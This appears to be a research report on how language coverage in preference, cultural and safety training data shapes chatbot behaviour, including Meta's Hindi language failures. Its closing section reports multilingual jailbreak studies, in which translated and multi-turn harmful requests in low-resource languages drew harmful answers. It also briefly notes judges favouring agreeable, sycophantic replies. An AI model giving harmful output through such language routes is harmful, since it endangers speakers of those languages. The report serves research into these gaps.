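Meta responded by choosing prompts whose replies received widely varying scores, reasoning that a hard prompt produces both good and bad replies. However, the report's description of reinforcement learning still lists low scores as an alternative criterion, so it is unclear whether the team dropped the old rule completely. The new rule may well be better, but the team gives no breakdown of the prompts chosen by variance and no user test comparing the two rules, so the published evidence establishes only the old rule's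 problems.

Meta's reward models also made many mistakes on new data. One trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on 62 percent of comparisons from the next batch of existing conversations and 55 percent of those from live chats with annotators. Guessing would give 50 percent. Some of the variance Meta selects for is therefore probably noise.

### English replies to Hindi speakers

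Meta's chatbots often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and sometimes added English translations that nobody had requested. Meta found that the reward model favored English replies to Hindi prompts. Training on more Hindi prompts wouldn't have fixed this, because the reward model would have scored those replies wrongly too.

Selecting by variance may have made the problem worse. On a hard test set, 75 percent of replies to Hindi users were in the wrong language. If the language varied at random from one reply to the next, about 90 percent of groups of eight replies would contain both English and Hindi. If the reward model scored English replies higher, the scores in these groups would vary more, so the sampler would select their prompts more often, and each update would push the model further towards English. This is an inference from how the selection rule works, and Meta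 doesn't report whether it happened.

To fix the problem, the team built fine-tuning and preference datasets from failures in live traffic. It also collected preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias. On the hard test set, wrong-language replies fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4 percent to 1.1 percent. Evidently, a developer can repair a severe language failure with targeted data once it notices the failure.

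The rates that Meta tracked across versions are less impressive. Between the January and March 2025 versions, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62 to 86 percent for Hindi and from 45 to 87 percent for Hindi written in Latin letters. Oddly, the model failed more often here than on the hard test, perhaps because the hard test closely resembled the new training data.

Spanish started at 58 percent and reached 98 percent, so even a language with plentiful text can have this problem. Meta doesn't publish these rates for other languages. It also doesn't report how often its selection rules chose prompts in any language, so we can't tell from the Hindi case whether the sampler neglected Hindi speakers.

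### People missing from the traffic

Meta could collect examples of the Hindi failure because people were still writing to the chatbots in Hindi. If most of them had left, the traffic would have contained fewer examples. Meta also has a strong reason to use recent traffic. The team trained one copy of a model on prompts from users of the latest version and another on prompts from users of earlier versions. In a test with users, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6 percent more engagement depth (how much active users chat) and 1.6 percent more breadth (how many people take part).

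Meta publishes no figures on who gave up on the product or why, so the claim that recent traffic under-represents these people is an inference. Suppose Hausa speakers send 1 percent of prompts at launch, and poor replies drive away a fifth of the remaining Hausa speakers with each new version while everyone else stays. After eight versions, they would send about 0.17 percent of prompts. If Meta matched its training prompts to current traffic each time, a check against that traffic would never find Hausa speakers under-represented.

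Engagement depth, one of Meta's measures, could even improve as these users leave, because it is averaged only over people who engaged during the test. Suppose 90 users send 20 messages each and ten Hausa speakers send two each, for an average of 18.2. If the Hausa speakers stop sending messages, the average rises to 20. The breadth measure would reflect the loss if they left during the test, but not if they left before it began.

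People who have never used the product don't appear in the traffic either. It may be unavailable where they live, or work so poorly in their language that they never start. Meta also gets prompts from contractors, researchers and content specialists, who test each version and give feedback. The company could pay Hausa speakers to do this testing whether or not any of them use the chatbots.

The size of this drop in user traffic is uncertain. Many people will tolerate a poor reply or switch to English instead of leaving. Preset language targets could also keep a group's share of the training prompts steady as its traffic falls, at least while enough of its prompts remain.

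The model can also pick up bad habits from the conversations of people who stay. Meta trains it to write the next reply in a conversation that contains replies from an earlier version. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier replies. Earlier English replies in a Hindi conversation might similarly lead the model to keep replying in English.

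User ratings are not neutral either. Meta found that the balance of positive and negative reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic roleplay and image generation, so a model trained to predict reactions could learn to recognize the type of request instead of judging the reply. It could learn a similar shortcut if people in some countries rate replies more often than people in others. Meta uses two of these signals to help rank example answers but advises against using them directly in reinforcement learning.

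Meta also uses traffic from outside its character chatbots. Its training data include people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

### What other developers disclose

Most other developers describe their difficulty filters more clearly than their language mix. The table compares Meta's chatbot report with four other accounts. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) is a post about its general-purpose models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The others are Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and NVIDIA's two reports on its Nemotron 3 models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

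| Report | Difficulty rule | Languages | Mix after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Favors high reward variance | Adjusts by locale and language, without giving targets | No figures by language |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Removes easy data, then keeps medium-to-hard prompts | No breakdown for alignment training | No figures |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | Removes prompts solved at least six times in eight | 4.3% of fine-tuning examples and 2.0% of preference prompts come from a multilingual dataset | Figures by dataset and type of task |
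| *Qwen3 Technical Report*, reasoning stage | Wants prompts that are learnable but as hard as possible | Not among its four criteria | 3,995 problems from a broad range of subjects |
| Nemotron 3 (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | Moves from easy to hard prompts (Nano) | Uses parallel texts and translated English examples (Ultra) | Keeps the ratio of task types fixed (Nano) |

Removing only the easy prompts keeps more prompts in languages the model handles poorly than the 20-to-80-percent filter, which Lambert associates with models such as Phi-4 and MiMo. But training for Llama 4 and Olmo 3 also discards groups of responses with identical rewards. A Hausa prompt that the model always fails could therefore pass the easy-prompt filter but contribute nothing to training.

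Meta used other Llama models to label easy examples in Llama 4's fine-tuning data, and removed more than half of the data. For the largest version, it removed 95 percent. Suppose 2 percent of the original examples were in Hausa. If the models labeled none of them easy and Meta removed exactly half of the data, Hausa's share would double to 4 percent, but if they mistakenly labeled all of them easy, none would remain. Meta's post mentions 200 languages in pretraining but doesn't show which outcome is closer to what happened.

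*Olmo 3* has an unusually full breakdown. After filtering, the reasoning model's reinforcement learning set had 104,869 prompts:

- 30,186 for following precise instructions
- 30,186 for mathematics
- 23,110 for coding
- 21,387 for general chat

The breakdown has no multilingual entry, and the WildChat prompts were all in English. Other datasets may have included prompts in other languages, but the multilingual share seems to have shrunk at each stage of alignment training.

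Some of the Olmo team's other filters could remove languages unintentionally. For one set of chat prompts, the team had another model write eight answers to each prompt and measured how closely the answers overlapped with a reference answer. It then removed prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8. If the model replied in English to a Hausa prompt with a Hausa reference answer, the overlap would be close to zero and the filter would remove the prompt. The team also removed fine-tuning examples with too many Chinese characters. In mathematics, it halved the number of prompts for eight kinds of problem that the model did especially badly on, instead of giving those areas extra training.

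For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team reused prompts it had filtered using the 7-billion-parameter model's results, because it lacked the time and computing power to filter them again. A larger model may be much better in some languages and only a little better in others, so the smaller model's difficulty estimates could be less accurate for the larger model in some languages than in others.

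Like Meta, the Olmo team had to limit popular characters. One called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in a draft set of 57,819 chat samples, or about 2.2 percent. Meta's limit of 3 percent would have allowed this, but the Olmo team capped each character at ten appearances.

Alibaba and NVIDIA protect variety mainly by subject or type of task. NVIDIA's sampler gradually lowers its target pass rate during training while keeping the ratio of task types fixed. When progress stalls, NVIDIA measures the pass rates again and builds a new schedule. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, lists task types such as mathematics, coding, search and chat. Selecting prompts by difficulty therefore can't shift training from chat to mathematics, but it could still shift chat training from Hausa to English. Keeping the ratio of languages fixed as well would prevent that if the Hausa prompts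 produced useful groups.

While preparing data for the first stage of reasoning training, Alibaba's team had a model attempt each problem several times. If none of the answers appeared correct, people checked them by hand. This check could help in languages where a verifier makes many mistakes, since it could keep a problem from being discarded over a formatting error like those Zhou and colleagues found in Japanese.

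Language counts also may not show where the requests came from. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA translated English examples in mathematics, code and science into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, and reused older synthetic data for other languages. Translated examples may teach a model to solve equations in Hindi, but they will include few questions that only people in India would ask. Cohere also used machine translation for *Command A* (2025), along with multilingual preferences from human annotators. Its smaller Tiny Aya models support more than 70 languages, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), but that number doesn't show how much alignment training each language received.

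*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the training stages of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but not how Moonshot chose the prompts. Kimi K2.5's reinforcement learning covered coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks.

The survey also describes a newer method that could reduce the problem of zero-variance groups. Developers first train several specialist models, called teachers, and then one general model, the student. The student writes its own answers, and at each token, training moves its probabilities closer to those of the relevant teacher. If s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v, the quantity to reduce is

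difference = Σ s(v) log(s(v) / t(v))

This is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. The student can therefore learn from a Hausa prompt even if all eight of its answers are wrong, as long as the teacher would have answered differently. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten teachers. Lambert and Timbers say Nemotron's cover areas such as reasoning, code, mathematics and agent tasks, and mention no teacher for a particular language. If the teacher's Hausa is as poor as the student's, the student will learn little from it or copy its mistakes.

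## What public preference datasets contain and who supplied them

Companies publish little about their own prompt pools, so outsiders who want to know which requests are missing mostly have to study public datasets. Academic researchers and smaller developers also train on these datasets directly. A preference dataset can leave people out in its prompts, its responses or its judgments. For a Hausa speaker, it might lack questions like hers, responses that offer what she wants, or judgments from people with her needs.

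### Cultural content at each stage of training

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the data at each stage of training involves culture. The team, from the AI company Cohere's research lab, used Cohere's model Command A to label 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets. The labels recorded each sample's subject, the user's task, any country the sample depended on and whether it had cultural content, such as a custom, a moral attitude, a stereotype or a reference to local food or money. The model read the whole text of pretraining samples but only the user's messages in samples from later stages.

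| Dataset | Type of data | Samples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Preferences | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

*Figures from Sahu and colleagues.*

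The paper describes a consistent decline from pretraining through fine-tuning and preference data to reasoning data. Its figures don't quite fit this, because UltraFeedback has a higher share of cultural prompts than Dolci. UltraFeedback contains fewer cultural prompts, about 11,000 compared with Dolci's 182,000, but only because the whole dataset is much smaller.

The mix of subjects explains the reversal. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the tagged Dolci prompts but 4 percent of UltraFeedback's, and math problems rarely mention culture. If each dataset kept its own rate of cultural content within every subject but had UltraFeedback's mix of subjects, the shares would be 51 percent for CulturaX, 20 for Dolci, 18 for UltraFeedback and 8 for OpenThoughts. That restores the decline, although the gap between Dolci and UltraFeedback is small and the OpenThoughts figure depends mostly on about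 1,300 of its prompts.

The largest drop comes right after pretraining, and some of the paper's methods probably exaggerate it. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so English makes up only about 12 percent of the sample. They also found that adding languages to a dataset raises its share of cultural content at first, then has little further effect. A sample in proportion to the full dataset might therefore contain less than 65 percent cultural content. Documents also tend to be longer than prompts, which gives them more chances to mention a festival or a currency. On the other hand, they left the code and tool-use sections out of Dolci, so its true share of cultural content is probably below 12 percent.

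Annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Three annotators per language labeled 100 prompts from another dataset, Aya, in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Their agreement about culture ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means full agreement. They agreed much more about whether a prompt depended on a particular country. Such noisy labels could hardly produce the gap between 65 and 12 percent by themselves, but they leave the gap between 12 and 18 percent in doubt.

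The definition of culture also covers a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean, and the tagger labeled 95 percent of all translation requests as cultural. By the paper's figures, translation accounts for more than a quarter of the cultural prompts in the datasets it pools for this comparison, which exclude CulturaX. The question about weevils in cowpeas might not count, because under the tagger's instructions, writing in a particular language isn't enough. The cultural share is therefore a poor measure of whether a dataset covers Hausa speakers.

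Pretraining data is also an odd target for alignment training, which should prepare a model for the requests it will get. ShareLM, a collection of conversations that users contributed, is a better target because it contains real prompts, which Sahu and colleagues tagged in the same way. By that standard, Dolci has about half as much cultural content as it should, UltraFeedback has about three quarters, and PRISM has twice as much.

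ShareLM represents only people who use chatbots and choose to share their conversations. Matching its share wouldn't guarantee a good mix of places either. In the cultural part of CulturaX, only one of the 50 most common locations is in Africa, even though the team sampled the languages almost evenly. Sahu and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much cultural data a model needs. Dolci's 182,000 cultural prompts might be enough, or later training might overwrite what the model learns from them.

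### Training with cultural labels

Sahu and colleagues then tested two ways of using their tags. In the first, they took a fine-tuned model and trained it further on only the cultural part of a multilingual version of Dolci. This barely changed its cultural test scores and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points.

In the second, they trained a 3.35-billion-parameter base model on the whole dataset, with the tags written into the examples. A prompt might end with tags for its subject, task and country, and the answer would begin with similar tags. They removed the prompt's tags from half of the examples and randomly dropped some tags from the rest, so that the model would also learn to work without them.

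The labels raised accuracy from 65.4 to 73.4 percent on NormAd, which asks whether someone's behavior is acceptable in a given country. They also added 6 points on a test of stereotypes and 2.3 on a general knowledge exam, without changing the average in mathematics. However, the 8-point gain on NormAd comes from one of four ways of running the test.

| Language of the test | Model's response | Without labels | With labels |
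|---|---|---|---|
| Several languages | Answer only | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Several languages | Reasoning first | 68.6% | 64.7% |
| English | Answer only | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| English | Reasoning first | 70.6% | 66.9% |

*Accuracy on NormAd, from Sahu and colleagues.*

When the model reasoned before answering, the labels lowered its accuracy by about 4 points in both settings. The team ran each test once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

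The labels didn't add missing knowledge. BLEnD tests everyday facts about different places, and accuracy on the Hausa versions of its questions about northern Nigeria was 11.4 percent without the labels and 11.6 percent with them. The training data probably couldn't have taught the model much about life there, because the team made its multilingual version by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

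### Who wrote the prompts and judged the answers

Other papers describe more clearly who supplied the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset and compares it with two older ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes NVIDIA's dataset of the same name. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) presents a French government website where the public can compare models. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) covers an early release from Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind.

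| Dataset | Size | Languages | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | English | 115 crowdworkers |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | 33,000 comparisons | 96 detected | Visitors to the site |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 99% English | 1,500 participants |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 samples | English and 13 others | More than 6,400 paid specialists |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 34% English, the rest French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
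| compar:IA | More than 250,000 votes | 89% French | Visitors to the site |

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, relies on the fewest people. Its 115 crowdworkers made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's taste could noticeably affect the dataset. PRISM drew its participants from 75 countries (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*), but almost all of its conversations are in English. A Nigerian participant's English conversations could include her own opinions, but they would teach a model very little about answering in Hausa.

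Language counts can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as entirely in English, while Sahu and colleagues found 64 languages in it using a language detector. Stray foreign phrases and detection errors probably account for much of the difference, and they may also inflate the count of 96 languages in the Chatbot Arena release.

HelpSteer3-Preference deliberately includes languages other than English, which make up about a fifth of its samples. Chinese makes up 30 percent of these, followed by Korean, French and Spanish, and Indonesian has the fewest, with about 170 samples. There are none in Hindi, Arabic, Bengali or any African language. The paper breaks down code prompts, a separate group, only by programming language, so it is unclear whether any of them are in a language other than English.

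These proportions come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share before April 2023. Wang and colleagues took the multilingual prompts from it and kept its balance of languages. They suggest that these prompts may be easier than the others because people expected little from the models of the time in languages other than English and so asked simpler questions. A dataset built from past use can therefore still reflect an old model's weaknesses after newer models have overcome them.

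The rules for judges can also leave people out. NVIDIA's contractors recruited fluent speakers, but each judge had to justify every choice in 10 to 50 English words, so someone who speaks only Korean probably couldn't have taken part. The team also set aside outlying votes, then removed samples on which the judges still disagreed strongly. This makes the data more consistent but can remove requests that different people want answered differently.

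compar:IA asks much less of its users, who don't need an account and can type whatever they like. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts. Natural science and technology made up 18 percent of its topic labels and education another 14 percent, which may reflect heavy use in schools and universities. Law and health each had just over 3 percent. Because the site collects no information about age, occupation or location, nobody can check which French speakers it represents or give more weight to those it misses.

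Termignon and colleagues expect the data to have few professional or confidential requests because the site may publish any prompt. A lawyer, for example, is unlikely to paste in a client's contract. The site also withholds a conversation from the public dataset if an automated check finds personal data in it, which removes about 5 percent of conversations. The check probably removes a larger share of some kinds of request, such as questions about the user's own illness or debts, which are hard to ask without personal details.

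The task given to judges also affects what a dataset rewards. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, while people on Chatbot Arena compared models and voted for the answer they liked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that when one response agreed with the user more than the other, it won about 59 percent of the time in both datasets, but only 52 percent in Community Alignment.

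The gap was wider for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. On Chatbot Arena, judges preferred the more agreeable response 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, judges preferred the less agreeable response slightly more often. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the results can't show how much of the contrast comes from the judges.

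### Diverse people choosing between similar answers

Recruiting diverse judges does little good if all the responses express the same view. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by surveying 15,000 people, recruited to be nationally representative, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose one of four responses to each. Three responses differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

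The researchers placed the choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. People within every country varied widely on both. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and almost all the answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 percent of the people had preferences in the range the models covered.

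The 41 percent figure understates how well the models serve people if many were happy with the ordinary Llama answer, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked it. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

Similar responses hide differences in preference for a mathematical reason. Suppose a person's score for a response depends on its quality, q, and on its position on one of these scales, v, which is +1 for a religious response and −1 for a secular one. The number t shows how much this person favors religious responses, and is negative for someone who prefers secular ones. The Bradley–Terry formula depends on the difference between the two scores, which is now

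d = (q_A − q_B) + t × (v_A − v_B)

If both responses are secular, v_A − v_B is zero and t disappears from the formula. Devout and secular people will both split their votes evenly between two equally good secular responses, and adding more people won't reveal any difference between the two groups. If A is religious and B is secular, someone with t = 1 chooses A 88 percent of the time and someone with t = −1 chooses it 12 percent of the time. A model can't learn about differences that are missing from the responses in its preference dataset, just as it learns nothing under GRPO from rollouts with identical rewards.

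Ordinary sets of four responses from the models included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average, and one that emphasized security 30 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values, which raised the two figures to 60 and 53 percent.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn the missing values from PRISM's prompts. They compared PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, with a more varied set that one model had written together. After fine-tuning on the original responses, models expressed the target value more strongly than before in only about half of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. After fine-tuning on the varied set, they did so in 70 to 90 percent. An AI judge both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the experiment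 shows that the values became learnable but doesn't show whether real users were happier.

Community Alignment uses this method for the opening responses in each conversation. Its 3,603 annotators, who are separate from the 15,000 survey participants, wrote their own prompts and judged responses to a shared set. At least ten annotators judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset can show where people disagree, unlike HH-RLHF and PRISM, where only one person judged the responses to each prompt. But Community Alignment has no annotators in Africa, and the method varies only the values that the model can express. A model with little information about northern Nigeria may write four different answers about storing cowpeas without including one that a farmer there could use.

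*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) bases its preference data on the Integrated Values Survey, whose nationally representative samples avoid relying on whoever visits a website or signs up for paid work. But a survey of values doesn't record what people would ask a chatbot, so it can't fill gaps in the prompts.

### Usage logs as a yardstick

Public chat logs are the easiest way to check which requests a preference dataset neglects, but each covers a particular group of users. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced a log of a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related site, warns that most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers the WildChat log closer to people's real needs, because its users were trying to get things done. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced that log, found more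 languages in it than in the other logs examined.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) tested how different these sources are. A classifier trained to identify which of seven datasets an English conversation came from, using only the user's messages, was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. It was most accurate on HH-RLHF, where it identified 86 percent of conversations correctly. This suggests that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were paid and given instructions, wrote messages unlike those in the other datasets.

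Suh and Chang also selected conversations so that paired datasets matched in topic, task type, number of turns and message length. A classifier could still tell the paired datasets apart 75 to 83 percent of the time, only 3 to 6 points less than before the matching. A developer could therefore match a preference dataset to real use on all four measures and still miss many differences in what people ask and how they phrase it.

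WildChat also differs from the traffic of a mainstream product. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. By the end of the period, 49 percent of Copilot requests were simple factual lookups and 12 percent asked the model to write something. In WildChat's final days before September 2024, 17 percent were lookups and 55 percent asked for writing. A dataset in which a third of the prompts ask for writing would underrepresent writing compared with WildChat but overrepresent it nearly threefold compared with Copilot.

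Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents skilled, heavy users and contains many automated requests. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of WildChat's users have only one conversation, which seems to contradict this. But WildChat identifies users by IP address, which can change, so one person may appear as several. Hicke and Tomlinson also base their conclusion partly on the kinds of tasks users brought, which resemble those of Copilot's most active users.

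Copilot's requests are also an imperfect basis for comparison, because it was part of a search engine, which probably attracted factual questions, and Hicke and Tomlinson studied only its English interface. They also found that the mix of requests changed mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones, while individuals mostly kept their habits. A log from a product's first year can therefore miss the kinds of requests that later users make.

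Companies can check public logs against their own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used conversations from WildChat's public logs and from recent ChatGPT traffic to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. WildChat roughly indicated which failures would be more common, but the ChatGPT traffic gave more accurate predictions. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison between a preference dataset and a company's logs by language or user group.

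Donated conversations may help outsiders avoid this problem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collects them from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It records each conversation's language and sorts the conversations into the same 24 topics that OpenAI uses in its own reports, so they can be compared directly with those of ChatGPT's users as a whole. It also adds finer topics, because a category such as "seeking information" can include both medical symptoms and celebrity trivia. People who volunteer their conversations may still differ from other users.

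### Rare in the data or rare in use

Several of these datasets have the same gaps, but that doesn't mean people rarely make the missing requests. Requests in African languages are the clearest example. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are in English, PRISM is almost entirely in English, and Community Alignment and HelpSteer3-Preference include no African languages. Given how many people speak Hausa, the gap reflects how developers collected the data at least as much as what people need. We can't tell from the number of speakers how often they currently use chatbots in Hausa, but donated conversations from Nigeria could help answer that.

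Professional and confidential requests are probably rare in public data because people know others may read what they write. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users were more likely to use it for professional tasks, so such requests may be common in private use. Collecting more conversations from public websites won't correct this. Termignon and colleagues suggest separate sites for professionals, with controlled access.

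Long conversations are also scarce. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) finds that more than 60 percent of WildChat conversations and 67 percent of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of one message and one reply. The median conversation in its own collection has eight turns, but participants also had to describe their tasks and expectations for the researchers, so that figure may overstate how long people normally talk to a chatbot. HelpSteer3-Preference supplies some longer conversations, with an average of 3.5 turns of context before the response that people judge.

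Some requests are missing because developers removed them. NVIDIA filtered potentially unsafe prompts out of HelpSteer3-Preference, so the PIN request is unlikely to appear there in any language. Such requests are probably also rare in ordinary use, and developers usually cover them in separate safety datasets.

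## Safety data and safety behaviour across languages

Researchers have checked public safety datasets language by language and tested released models with harmful requests in dozens of languages. They found much less safety data in Hausa and similar languages than in English, and models' answers were often less safe in those languages. It is harder to show that the shortage of data causes the unsafe answers.

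### Public safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru audited 20 public datasets in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026). They judged each language slice separately, because a dataset in 14 languages may have careful data in some and a few hundred machine-translated prompts in others. The audit includes seven slices in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

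For each slice, the auditors recorded who wrote the examples, whether a native speaker reviewed them, how well annotators agreed and whether outsiders could get the data. They checked each paper's claims against its methods section and the released files. One auditor judged each slice, and the team discussed only the doubtful cases, so nobody knows how often a second auditor would have judged differently.

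| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

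*Data available for each type of harm, from Onuoha and colleagues. Native text originated in the language itself.*

Neither African language has any native data on self-harm or sexual content. For self-harm in Hausa, the auditors found no translated data either. People often mention these subjects indirectly, so prompts translated from English may miss the words a Hausa speaker in distress would use.

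The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps. French has no native data on misinformation, but Swahili does because researchers collected tweets around an election. Fraud isn't one of the six categories, so the table doesn't show whether any Hausa dataset covers the PIN request.

Five of the seven Hausa slices are native text, compared with three of the eight French ones, but most of the five are of limited use. One has labels only for sentiment, and another consists of 14 test prompts by a single author. The other three have labels for hate or offensive speech, but one was never released and another is available only on request. That leaves the 6,644 Hausa tweets in the AfriHate dataset. Papers can also describe more data than has been released. The paper on TukaBench, a jailbreak test, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 have been released.

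Only six of the 25 slices have a figure for how well annotators agreed in that language. The two Hausa figures are fairly good, at 0.66 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The lowest, 0.13, comes from a Swahili slice in an otherwise careful dataset. Some teams have a good reason to avoid having several people label the same abusive posts, since they want to protect annotators from harm, but this leaves the labels unchecked.

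UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for ten African languages, provides the best numerical comparison. It used machine translation to produce the same kinds of material in Hausa and Swahili, and scored the translations automatically, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but both were released. Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the problem was specific to policy documents.

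Onuoha and colleagues consider this a controlled comparison because both languages went through the same steps. However, the translation system or the automatic scorer may work less well on formal Hausa. One native speaker per language checked only 20 samples.

Most of these datasets are for training classifiers or testing models, and companies may have better Hausa data of their own. The audit shows what data an outside developer could find, which may differ from the data used to train any particular model.

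### Research on African languages

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 50 most relevant of about 1,500 papers. They found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions. They attribute safety failures to uneven pretraining, a shortage of native preference data, poor transfer from other languages and tests that overlook local harms. These explanations come from the reviewed papers, and the review doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

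Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, falsely advised in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people. This example is similar to the question about weevils in cowpeas. A safety test translated from English would probably not mention the local products.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) ranks languages to help researchers decide which to include in future safety benchmarks. Its four levels are fully ready, mostly ready, emerging and foundational support needed. The ranking is based on the amount of text, how well models perform, the number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but only 58 were eligible for the top three levels: the 57 in a widely used translation dataset and Nigerian Pidgin.

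African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text, while French makes up about 7 percent. On a set of seven tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 percent in English and 67 percent across 14 African languages. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, averaged 70 percent in English and 40 percent across the African languages.

Readiness here means that researchers could build a good test in the language, not that models are safe in it. Using the ranking to set priorities may delay work longest on the languages in which models do worst. A sampler that favors middling pass rates has a similar drawback.

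### Harmful requests to released models

Early tests found large differences between languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got GPT-4 to give harmful answers 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for high-resource languages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that the risk of harmful content was about three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

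In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. When they sent a single translated request, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful responses more than 10 percent of the time in any language. Its highest rates were 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili.

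They contrast this with a rate of 83 percent that Deng and colleagues measured in Swahili on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The improvement is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest. Deng and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the 83 percent rate probably comes from that test.

Conversations with several turns were much less safe. Marx and Dunaiski tested each model on 55 machine-translated conversations of this kind, then asked native speakers to hold similar ones with three of the models.

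| Language | Range across seven models | Average, machine translation | Average, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

*Share of multi-turn conversations with a harmful response, from Marx and Dunaiski. The English conversations needed no translation.*

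Onuoha and colleagues link these results to their audit, which found that public safety data in Hausa and Swahili consists mostly of single messages, and that the only multi-turn data that fits their categories is synthetic and machine-translated. They suggest that developers fixed the failures for which data existed, but say this correspondence does not prove a cause.

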